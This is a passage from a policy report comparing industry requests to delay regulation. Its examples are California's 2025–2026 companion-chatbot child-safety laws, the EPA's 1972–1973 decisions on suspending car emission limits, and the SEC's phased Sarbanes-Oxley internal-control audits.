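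Every two years, an outside auditor will check whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with California's law. The audit is mostly procedural, but legislators wrote the duties that the auditor checks, whereas in Illinois developers largely write the safety frameworks that auditors will hold them to. The public will see less in California than in Illinois, though, because a company has to publish only a high-level summary of the audit. The attorney general can get the full report only for cause.

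Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $5 million, five times the maximum for a first violation of the Illinois audit law.

### SB 243 loses its audit

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in 2025. An earlier version would have required regular third-party audits with published summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. It would also have made companies take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. The trade associations TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill.

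On 4 September, a week before the final vote, legislators removed the audits, leaving companies to report on their own crisis referrals and protocols. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) records that the Assembly also narrowed the duties, exempted certain products and delayed the operative date. The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its backing in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025). It objected to the exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and to a rule that protected children only if a company had "actual knowledge" of their ages, which it thought companies could easily ignore.

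TechNet wrote in a 2026 letter on SB 1119, quoted by the Assembly committee, that legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 243 "following industry engagement" about compliance burdens and the risk of disclosing company secrets. A lobby group has a reason to exaggerate its success, but the letter is still better evidence of industry influence than any for SB 53, which lost its audit requirement in the same month as SB 243.

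Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and its main duties took effect less than three months later. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise be misled, maintain a self-harm protocol, and remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

### The veto of AB 1064

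Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have gone further. It would have banned offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. The bill relied on this ban rather than an audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that California's AB 1064 would discourage innovation and affect many AI tools besides companion chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. On 5 September, legislators narrowed the bill so that it would apply only to companion chatbots. They also removed whistleblower protections and a limit on training AI with children's information, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025).

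Newsom vetoed it anyway, because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A cautious company might have decided that it could never rule out a forbidden reply and barred all minors. SB 1119 later adopted a duty to take reasonable measures, which avoids this problem but leaves more room to argue about whether a company has done enough.

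In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill the following year. He signed that bill, SB 1119, eleven months later.

### The ballot proposals

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, each proposed a ballot measure on children and chatbots in California, where voters can pass laws directly. They dropped their competing measures in January 2026 and backed a joint one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. KQED also reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session.

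The joint measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romantic relationships with them. It would also have required age checks, parental controls and outside child-safety audits. OpenAI accepted this audit requirement five months before its June paper recommended yearly federal audits of frontier developers.

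Other child-safety groups objected to both the measure and how it was negotiated. LAist reports a complaint that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without groups that had worked with Bauer-Kahan. One of those groups, Children Now, found "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. In March, critics published an open letter opposing OpenAI "writing its own regulations".

OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted their ballot measure campaign. The Assembly committee notes that supporters and opponents of SB 1119 both seemed to prefer legislation to a ballot measure. The bill then built on the framework in the abandoned measure, so OpenAI helped shape the legislation even though its proposal never went to voters.

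### How industry responded to SB 1119

*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and three other associations, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The associations liked that the bill used the state's existing age-check system, which would spare companies from building their own.

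They asked legislators to take "a longer view" and learn from SB 243 first, but incorrectly wrote that it "only goes into effect starting July 1, 2027". Only the law's annual reporting requirement starts on that date. Its main duties had already applied to companies for more than three months when they wrote this.

TechNet made the argument more accurately, acknowledging that SB 243's main duties were in force and writing that there was no evidence yet of whether they worked. It called this a "sequencing problem". Its case for waiting would have been stronger if it had proposed a date for reviewing SB 243 or said which results would show that California needed a new law. Legislators chose 1 July 2027 as the start date for most of SB 1119's duties, the same day SB 243's reporting duty begins.

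TechNet also identified conflicts between the two laws. SB 243 required break reminders every three hours, for example, while SB 1119 required notices "periodically". Companies might also have needed two self-harm protocols. These complaints were easy to check against the texts, and legislators dealt with some of them by deleting SB 243's separate duties for known minors.

The Chamber objected to audits both on timing and in principle. It wrote that there were too few AI auditors and that companies had spent "millions of dollars" on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it named no company and gave no breakdown. It also wrote that third-party audits "generally do not advance safety objectives", an objection that a later start date would not resolve.

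The Chamber doubted that any auditor could judge a chatbot's emotional effects on a child, since researchers who had spent their careers on the subject had not reached clear conclusions. This is a good objection to auditing psychological harm, but a much weaker one to checking whether a company turned off notifications or followed its crisis protocol. California's accountants, who would profit from the work, told legislators in a letter that AI assurance was already within their profession's scope, which weakens the claim that nobody could do it.

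Legislators met many of industry's requests while keeping the audit.

| Request or objection from industry | Final law |
|---|---|
| Wait to learn from SB 243 | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| Give existing chatbots more time for risk assessments | Requires assessments only for new or substantially modified chatbots |
| Do not let the attorney general share audit reports with researchers | Keeps the reports confidential |
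| Remove punitive damages | No longer lists them |
| Replace the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which is too vague | Bans praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Do not restrict all use of children's personal information | Restricts information gathered through the chatbot |
| Drop the one-hour and two-hour limits | Keeps both as defaults that parents can change |
| Do not ban notifications at night and in school hours | Turns them off at all hours by default |

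Some of the late changes did not favour companies, as the row on notifications shows. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had suggested one of the changes that did, which was to require an audit every two years instead of every year.

### The date of the audit

The June version would have required yearly audits starting 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules for auditors. Those rules were due by 1 January 2028, so the requirement could have taken effect in late June 2028. If the attorney general had missed the deadline, the audits would have been delayed too, because the bill set no latest start date for them.

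| Bill and version | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, earlier version, 2025 | Regular audits | Not adopted |
| SB 243, signed October 2025 | None; companies report to the state | Reports from 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | None | None |
| Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | Included | Withdrawn |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | Every year | 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules |
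| SB 1119, signed September 2026 | Every two years | First audit by 1 January 2029 |

The final law gives companies about six months more than the June timetable, but the date no longer depends on a state official finishing a set of rules. A company must complete an audit before releasing a chatbot that first becomes public after 1 January 2029. It must also get a new audit before any major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. California's new auditor law, AB 1405, will set the rules on auditors' independence.

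A company with less than $500 million in yearly revenue needs no audit until 2032. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, had argued that audits and yearly risk assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. But revenue is a poor measure of the danger to children. Training a frontier model is expensive, but a small company can use another company's model to build a companion app with which thousands of children form intense relationships. Some of the apps most deliberately designed for emotional attachment may therefore escape audits the longest, though they must meet the other duties from July 2027.

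### OpenAI, Anthropic and the final amendments

OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, "strongly supports" the bill and lists independent audits among the provisions it favours. OpenAI did not ask for a later start, but it wrote that "continued study" during implementation would offer chances to improve key provisions. That leaves room to seek amendments before or after the duties begin.

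Legislators amended the bill on the same day. Among other changes, they limited when families can sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico. Families can now sue only over certain duties and only if a child suffers actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the amendments.

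The Senate passed the final bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. Forlini adds that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. That is mostly right, but companies that bar children must still check users' ages or give everyone the child protections. They must also publish a description of how they comply, and prosecutors can enforce both duties.

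Exemptions may matter more than start dates for some companies, because an exempt product may never have to comply, even after the rules take effect. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies' efforts to write state rules that would exempt some of their key products. SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the exemptions for video games and standalone voice devices carry over into the new law.

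### Google's federal proposal and the bills in Congress

Google wants Congress to make some of these protections national. In its June paper, it proposes requiring chatbots to provide crisis resources in response to self-harm queries, disclose that they are not people, filter out sexual and romantic content, and avoid promoting emotional dependency.

In 2026, Google asked Congress to ban game-like features, including "unpredictable, engagement-focused rewards". An earlier version of California's SB 243 contained a similar limit, which the state dropped in 2025. CCIA, Google's trade association, opposed that bill, though it may have been objecting to other provisions.

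Google's proposals for children have no start date and do not include age checks, time limits or outside audits, so they are narrower than SB 1119. They could still add to California's law, which restricts in-chat purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to the relationship but has no general ban on unpredictable rewards.

The best-known federal bill, the GUARD Act, is stricter. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Newsom's objection that AB 1064 could accidentally lead to a ban for minors would apply even more strongly to this bill, because its ban is intentional.

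Congress had not passed a child-safety law for chatbots when California acted in September 2026. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Padilla said the state was "filling the regulatory void". The FRONTIER Act and any federal child-safety bill for chatbots will lapse unless both chambers pass them by 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would not override California's SB 1119, because the act lets states protect children.

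### Australia and the United Kingdom

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry associations draft codes for their own sectors and submit them to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. If the Commissioner finds that a code protects the community adequately, she registers it and can enforce it. Otherwise, she can reject it and write a binding standard herself.

In June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five industry codes on child sexual abuse material and other illegal content, and they took effect that December. She rejected two others, which covered services such as messaging and file storage. Her replacement standards took effect in December 2024, so those services went a year longer without binding rules. A regulator could shorten this delay, and give companies less reason to submit a weak code, by preparing its own standard while industry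 is still drafting.

She also asked industry to redraft its code for search engines, because search companies had started adding generative AI to their products. Australia's system uses industry's technical knowledge, but industry doesn't decide whether a code is good enough. Newer codes cover companion chatbots directly and, since March 2026, have required companies to keep children from having sexual or self-harm conversations with them.

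In the United Kingdom, AI developers and child-protection organisations wanted to check whether models could produce child sexual abuse material. But creating or possessing such material is a crime even when the purpose is safety, and more preparation time would not have solved that problem. Companies said the criminal law prevented them from testing properly before release.

The government announced an amendment in November 2025, and the law now allows authorised testers to make these checks under safeguards. Officials could confirm the legal obstacle companies had complained about by reading the criminal law, and could remove it without postponing any safety duty. Developers can no longer cite that obstacle as a reason not to test. The change permits testing but does not itself require developers to do it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory.

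### Do companies ask for delay less often?

Trade associations ask for delay on child safety much as they do on catastrophic risk. In California, they wanted legislators to learn from SB 243 before passing SB 1119, and cited a shortage of auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also said SB 300, a 2026 bill to strengthen SB 243's rules on sexual content, was premature. Legislators shelved SB 300 in August, but probably because SB 1119 was about to replace the provisions that SB 300 would have changed.

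Individual companies look more willing to accept early start dates for child-safety rules than for catastrophic-risk rules. OpenAI supported SB 1119 about ten months before most of its requirements take effect, and Google asked for federal rules without asking for time to prepare. The difference is smaller than it was in 2025, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois audit law. Google, Meta and Amazon took part in private talks on SB 1119, so their public statements may not include everything they requested.

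Deaths and lawsuits are one possible reason for the difference. The cases on the Assembly committee's list include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. SB 1119 is named after him. Legislators arguing for catastrophic-risk rules mostly have to rely on forecasts and test results, which companies can more easily call speculative.

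Companies also gain less from delaying new safety laws when courts can already hold them liable. In a Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge rejected the chatbot company Character.AI's free-speech defence and allowed a product liability claim to proceed. The case later settled. Character.AI barred users under 18 after several lawsuits.

The industry continued to oppose regulation after the deaths, and the lawsuit by Raine's family seems to have changed OpenAI's product faster than it changed the industry's position on audits. OpenAI announced new parental controls on 2 September 2025, after the family sued. Two days later, California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 243.

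Public pressure better explains OpenAI's change of position. The rival ballot measures meant voters might adopt rules that companies had not negotiated, and OpenAI endorsed child-safety audits in the measure it agreed on with Common Sense Media. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had also urged AI companies to accept independent audits. Public pressure has less effect on trade associations, which can oppose a popular bill without attaching any one company's name to the objection, as they did in Illinois.

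The cost of compliance probably also matters. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with break reminders, parental controls and stronger default protections, ten days before its letter to Newsom. Meta had introduced parental controls and daily time limits for its chatbots in 2025. These companies would have less left to build to comply with a law, and the law would make their competitors provide similar protections. A company can also avoid most of SB 1119 by barring children, as Anthropic does. Frontier developers have no comparably simple way to avoid catastrophic-risk rules while still selling their best models.

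The timetable in SB 1119 fits this explanation. Product features similar to those that large companies already offer must be in place within ten months of the governor's signature. The first audit, which the associations resisted in 2025 and 2026, is not due for almost 28 months.

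## Car emissions: how a US regulator judged requests for delay

Most of the AI duties described so far are too new to show whether companies needed the time they asked for, but an older dispute over pollution from American cars has ended. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%. Carmakers could apply for one extra year, but had to prove they needed it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused their applications in 1972, lost in court, and granted the year with conditions in 1973.

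### The deadline and the test for moving it

Congress had some reason to distrust the industry. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The companies settled the case. The same year, carmakers agreed with the White House to reduce emissions significantly by 1980.

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 brought that goal forward. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due for 1976 models. Legislators knew that carmakers could not yet make such cuts and wanted to force them to develop the technology.

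The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the ruling that later decided the dispute, quotes the four conditions he had to find satisfied:

1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The companies had made "all good faith efforts" to meet the limits.
3. The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
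4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, nor other information had indicated that the technology was available.

The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, so they could not wait long for an answer.

### What the carmakers claimed and why the EPA refused

General Motors (GM) and Ford explained their difficulties at a Senate hearing in March 1972 (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972). Both were relying on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that burns off pollutants. GM had tested more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers and driven 380 experimental cars a total of 2.4 million miles. Some of these cars met the limits when new, but none had stayed within them for the 50,000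 miles the law required. Ford had built what it called "kitchen sink" cars, with almost every control device it was developing. All of them exceeded the limits by a wide margin within 15,000 miles.

GM also argued that the limits were too strict. It cited a federal report that estimated the cost of emission controls over a decade at $95.1 billion and the benefits at no more than $46.3 billion. This was an argument for changing the limits, and delaying them by a year would not have addressed it.

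In January 1972, the National Academy of Sciences reported that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger companies might still succeed if drivers replaced their catalysts, regulators averaged results across cars, and petrol with very little lead was widely sold, since lead ruins catalysts. Senator Thomas Eagleton pointed out that the carmakers were citing the Academy, which had relied mainly on them for its data. Its report was therefore weaker support for their case than it appeared.

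Five companies applied for the suspension. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and other control devices. Only one car had met both limits, and nobody had driven it 50,000 miles. The carmakers also kept poor records. They did not always specify the fuel, and they seldom repeated a test that had gone badly. EPA staff adjusted the results to predict how cars with the best equipment would perform.

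Henry Ford II had warned that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Two Key Decisions*. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five requests for delay on 12 May 1972. He concluded that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable and could probably comply in time.

### Who had to prove what

The four American applicants, Ford, GM, Chrysler and International Harvester, challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. In February 1973, the court agreed with the EPA on one important principle, that the agency could consider improvements engineers were likely to make before production began. If only finished technology had counted, a company could have won a delay by developing it slowly.

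The D.C. Circuit then divided the burden of proof. The companies held the test data, so they first had to show that they probably could not comply. They had done so, because no car had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles. The EPA could still refuse a delay if it predicted that the companies could comply, but it had to show that its prediction method was reliable, and the court found that it had not.

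The EPA's basic formula was simple:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which meant the cars would become cleaner with use. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emits 0.40 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.32 grams at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41. The Academy's gives 1.00 gram, more than twice the limit. The EPA never explained why it expected no deterioration.

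The EPA's prediction for GM had even weaker support. GM had done little testing of the type of converter the EPA thought best, so the agency took emissions from a GM engine with no converter and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on it. The EPA based its prediction that all three big carmakers could comply on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

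The judges also compared the harm that each mistake would cause. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a delay was safer than wrongly granting one, because the agency could relax the limits later but probably could not take back a delay that companies had relied on. The court disagreed, reasoning that the government would never shut the industry down because about one American job in seven depended on cars. Instead, it would relax the limits at the last minute to whatever the slowest company could manage. That would hurt the most advanced company, apparently Ford, which would already have equipped its factories for the stricter limits. Ford's cars might also drive worse than its competitors' because of the extra emissions equipment.

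The harm from an unnecessary delay looked smaller. The Academy expected one more year at the 1974 limits to have little effect on total emissions, since those limits already required 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than from uncontrolled cars. Strict limits could even increase emissions if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The court therefore required strong support for refusing a delay.

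The court's point about punishing the leader is persuasive, and it applies wherever a regulator sets a deadline that it will probably abandon. But when the judges compared the harms, they assumed that the delay would last one year. They insisted that the 1976 deadline was absolute, even though their reason for thinking the government would never close the factories in 1975 applied equally to 1976.

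The court gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to decide again instead of granting the suspension itself, because he had not ruled on good faith or examined the public interest separately from the technology. It reminded him that he could set interim limits and told him to let the companies challenge the EPA's method, which the agency had published only eleven weeks after the refusal. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges lacked the knowledge to assess the engineering. He would have had experts question each other at the original hearing, even if the decision took another 30 days.

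International Harvester's light trucks needed powerful engines for heavy loads, so they could not have met the limits even with more time. The court gave the company a different kind of relief, ruling that Congress had meant those limits for passenger cars.

### What suppliers and rivals told the EPA

New hearings began in March 1973. Ruckelshaus's second decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), reports that six cars in GM's latest test fleet had now completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits and two nearly did. The carmakers still said the technology was not ready, but they also stressed a problem that had received little attention in 1972. Nobody had ever mass-produced these converters, and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. A faulty part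 or a badly adjusted machine could stop the assembly lines.

Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from the carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made containers for catalysts, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and the catalyst maker W. R. Grace agreed less emphatically. Four other suppliers were more confident about their own production but did not deny that the overall process might have problems. All six suppliers stood to lose sales from a delay, so he gave their evidence particular weight.

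Suppliers also helped him reject weaker claims. Some carmakers had suggested that a melting catalyst might be dangerous, but Walker was willing to guarantee that it would not burn through its container. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of catalysts had failed in its tests, yet its data showed that one badly melted catalyst still removed 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

Five of the suppliers, which stood to gain from larger orders, warned that using converters on only some cars would raise the price of each converter. Ford and GM told the EPA that any increase would add no more than $45 to the price of a car.

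Foreign carmakers proved to the EPA that the 1975 limits were achievable, which American carmakers could not do. Every Honda that the agency tested with the company's new engine easily met the limits. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had also met them, though its engine used about 15 to 17% more fuel than a conventional one. But Ruckelshaus thought American companies would need well over five years to convert their factories to Honda's design, so these results did not prove that they could meet the limits by 1975.

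Testifying could be risky for a supplier. A representative of Engelhard, a leading catalyst maker, said Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because of its aggressive testimony in 1972. The EPA obtained six volumes of Chrysler's documents and held two more days of hearings. Chrysler had saved about $5 per car by choosing a competitor, but it had never tested that company's version of the catalyst in a car. Relative to sales, Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control as Ford and GM.

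The evidence did not settle whether Chrysler had retaliated. Ruckelshaus accepted "with serious reservations" that the company had acted in good faith. His deciding reason was that a finding of bad faith could have shut the company down in 1975 and harmed its workers. He was reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, and a fine would have been easier to impose.

### One more year, with limits in the meantime

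On 11 April 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension.

| Condition | May 1972 | April 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Not satisfied | Satisfied, because production failures could disrupt the economy |
| Good faith | Not decided | Satisfied, with reservations about Chrysler |
| Technology unavailable | Not proved | Satisfied, because too few models were certain to pass and mass production was risky |
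| Academy's findings | Not satisfied | Satisfied; the Academy expected many models to pass but doubted how they would perform in use |

EPA staff had improved their method. They showed the companies a draft, changed some disputed parts, and ran 250,000 calculations to allow for random variation between tests and cars. They were 95% confident that models making up at least 66% of the industry's sales would pass. The minimum share was 93% for GM, 55% for Ford and zero for Chrysler.

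Ruckelshaus chose to phase in converters, starting with California, which accounted for about a tenth of new car sales. He could instead have required them on every car or on none.

| Limits, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
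| California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus set a separate limit for California, which had bad smog, experience enforcing its own rules, and large cities far from other states. The state had proposed a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but he set it at 9 to make sure companies would need converters. He rejected a single national limit because it could have forced the least advanced companies to fit converters to most of their cars while the leaders fitted almost none. Under his plan, every company would learn to produce converters across its range of cars.

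Ford and GM had proposed introducing converters in California first, but they disliked the result because the national limits were much stricter than they wanted. Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed", while the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the decision "capitulation".

EPA staff expected the delay to have no measurable effect on carbon monoxide in 7 of the 25 regions that needed traffic controls to meet air-quality standards, which implies that they expected some harm in the other 18. Nader had warned in *The California Emission Experiment* that large cities would need measures such as petrol rationing. Ruckelshaus told senators that the delay would require some extra controls but was unlikely by itself to make rationing necessary.

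### How one year became several

Carmakers introduced catalytic converters, which the industry had called unready, on 1975 models. In March 1975, the EPA's new head, Russell Train, further delayed the final limits by extending the interim limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1977 models, according to a White House memorandum. A draft presidential statement from the White House attributes his decision to the sulfuric acid mist that converters emitted, which was a new health concern. In June, the White House (1975) proposed changing the limits themselves, citing that concern and the need to save fuel.

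Environmental Law Reporter (1977) counts three extensions by the EPA and Congress that together delayed the final limits to 1978 models. In 1976, the industry supported a filibuster that blocked a bill granting a fourth, and then faced a possible production shutdown. Congress conceded another delay in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models.

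The first extra year was justified. The production risk was specific, suppliers confirmed it even though they had a reason to deny it, and the interim limits roughly halved the pollution allowed from new cars. The 1972 refusal was poorly supported but may have been useful. Because they had no extension, the carmakers made the long-term commitments needed to put converters on every 1975 car, and their test results improved greatly in the eleven months after the refusal. Some of that progress would have happened anyway.

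The later extensions are harder to defend as a group. The acid mist was a new problem that the EPA could investigate for itself, but by 1977 the companies were relying on the threat of factory closures that the court had described in 1973. A charge on every car that exceeded the limits would have been a more believable penalty than shutting down factories.

### How accurate are predicted costs?

The expected cost of the 1975 limits also fell as the deadline approached. In January 1972, the Academy estimated that the new equipment would add about $214 to the price of a car compared with the 1973 system. In February 1973, its estimate was about $160, a quarter less. In January 1971, Ford had reported a 27% fuel penalty for its "kitchen sink" design. At the 1973 hearings, GM said its 1975 cars would use no more fuel than current ones. All of these figures were forecasts or results from prototypes.

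*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared the costs predicted for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the costs measured afterwards. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

Many of the high predictions were wrong about quantity rather than price. If a regulator expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter and only 700 do, the total is $700 million instead of $1 billion, even though the price was right. Harrington and colleagues trace such errors to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of predicting what would have happened without the rule. In these cases the rule costs less than predicted but also removes less pollution than expected.

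When forecasters overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, they had often failed to foresee new technology. This was especially common for rules that gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution and let them choose how. For federal environmental and workplace rules in general, however, predictions of unit cost were too low about as often as too high. Costs can also far exceed predictions, as they did when US companies first had to have their internal financial controls audited.

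These findings mostly concern regulators' forecasts, so they do not measure how much companies exaggerate. But regulators often get their figures from the companies, which benefit from high estimates. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, adds that the data are often confidential and come from very small samples.

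Good cost figures are scarce even after a rule takes effect. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that most of the studies examined how companies had complied, but only some examined parts of the cost per unit. A regulator can check a predicted price by asking suppliers for quotes, as the EPA could with converters. It is much harder to check how many companies will need the equipment or whether someone will invent a cheaper alternative.

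## Company accounts: phasing in audits of internal controls

American carmakers stretched a one-year delay into several years. Small US-listed companies gained even more, receiving a series of extensions and then a permanent exemption from a new audit requirement.

Congress created the duty to audit internal controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under section 404(a), a public company's managers must report every year on whether its internal financial controls work. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also examine the controls and publish an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had to write the rules and set the start dates. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that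 writes audit standards and inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision.

### What the auditor examines

In an ordinary audit, an accounting firm looks for significant errors in a company's accounts, while in a controls audit it tests the procedures meant to prevent or catch them. Suppose one employee can add a supplier to the payment system and also approve that supplier's invoices. If the employee is honest, the accounts will be correct and the company can pass the ordinary audit. The controls auditor should still report the problem, because nothing would stop a dishonest employee from paying a fake supplier. If the flaw is serious enough to count as a "material weakness", the company can't describe its controls as effective.

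Managers must judge their controls against a recognised outside framework, whereas the Illinois audit of AI developers mostly measures a company against its own framework. Auditors also had a method to start from, because they already examined controls at larger banks under a 1991 law. In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted, as a stopgap, the standard they used there. Companies therefore had less reason to say that no standard existed than AI developers have today.

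### The extensions

The SEC first proposed a single start date for all companies. The accountants' professional body, the audit firms Deloitte and Ernst & Young, and a committee of New York lawyers were among those who asked for more time. The SEC agreed in its final rule (Federal Register, 2003), writing that companies needed substantial time and resources to prepare and that the PCAOB needed time to consider a new audit standard. The audit firms' request was more believable because it would delay their own fees, although they also had to find staff for the work.

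The SEC gave the most time to companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. The duty would begin with the first fiscal year ending on or after the relevant date in the table.

| SEC decision | Larger companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, October 2002 | 15 September 2003 | 15 September 2003 |
| June 2003 | 15 June 2004 | 15 April 2005 |
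| February 2004 | 15 November 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | No change | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | No change | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | No change | Managers' reports, 15 December 2007; audits, 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | No change | Audits, 15 December 2009 |

The February 2004 extension gave companies and auditors time to apply the PCAOB's new standard. The SEC granted another extension in March 2005 because it had just appointed an advisory committee on smaller companies, and an outside group was writing guidance to help those companies assess their controls. Foreign companies got the same extension because they were busy with new European accounting rules. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2005) warned companies not to "slow down or delay" their preparations. The SEC granted the 2005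 extension without asking investors or the rest of the public for comments.

The advisory committee recommended the next extension in August 2005. The SEC granted it, and the SBA Office of Advocacy (2005), which represents small businesses within the federal government, strongly approved.

Small companies' best argument was that the audit cost them more in proportion to their size. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

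In 2007, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay for their managers' reports, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. Those reports began on time. But in 2008 the SEC postponed the audits again, this time to study what they would cost small companies (*SEC Delays 404(b) Compliance for Small Biz* (2008)). After another extension, Congress permanently exempted companies below $75 million from the audits in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010.

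Banks already filed similar reports under banking rules and had asked the SEC to accept those instead. The SEC let them write one report that met both sets of rules, but did not exempt them or give them more time.

### Predicted and actual costs

In 2003, the SEC predicted that the managers' reports would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year over three years. It assumed that costs would fall by 75% after the first year, which implies a first-year cost of about $182,000. The estimate left out the auditor's fee, partly because the PCAOB was responsible for the audit standard.

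Companies had warned that the SEC's earlier estimate was far too low. Intel said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. Eight commenters made the same general complaint, but few offered their own figures, and none gave a figure that would apply to companies of every size. The SEC raised its estimate after speaking to several of them.

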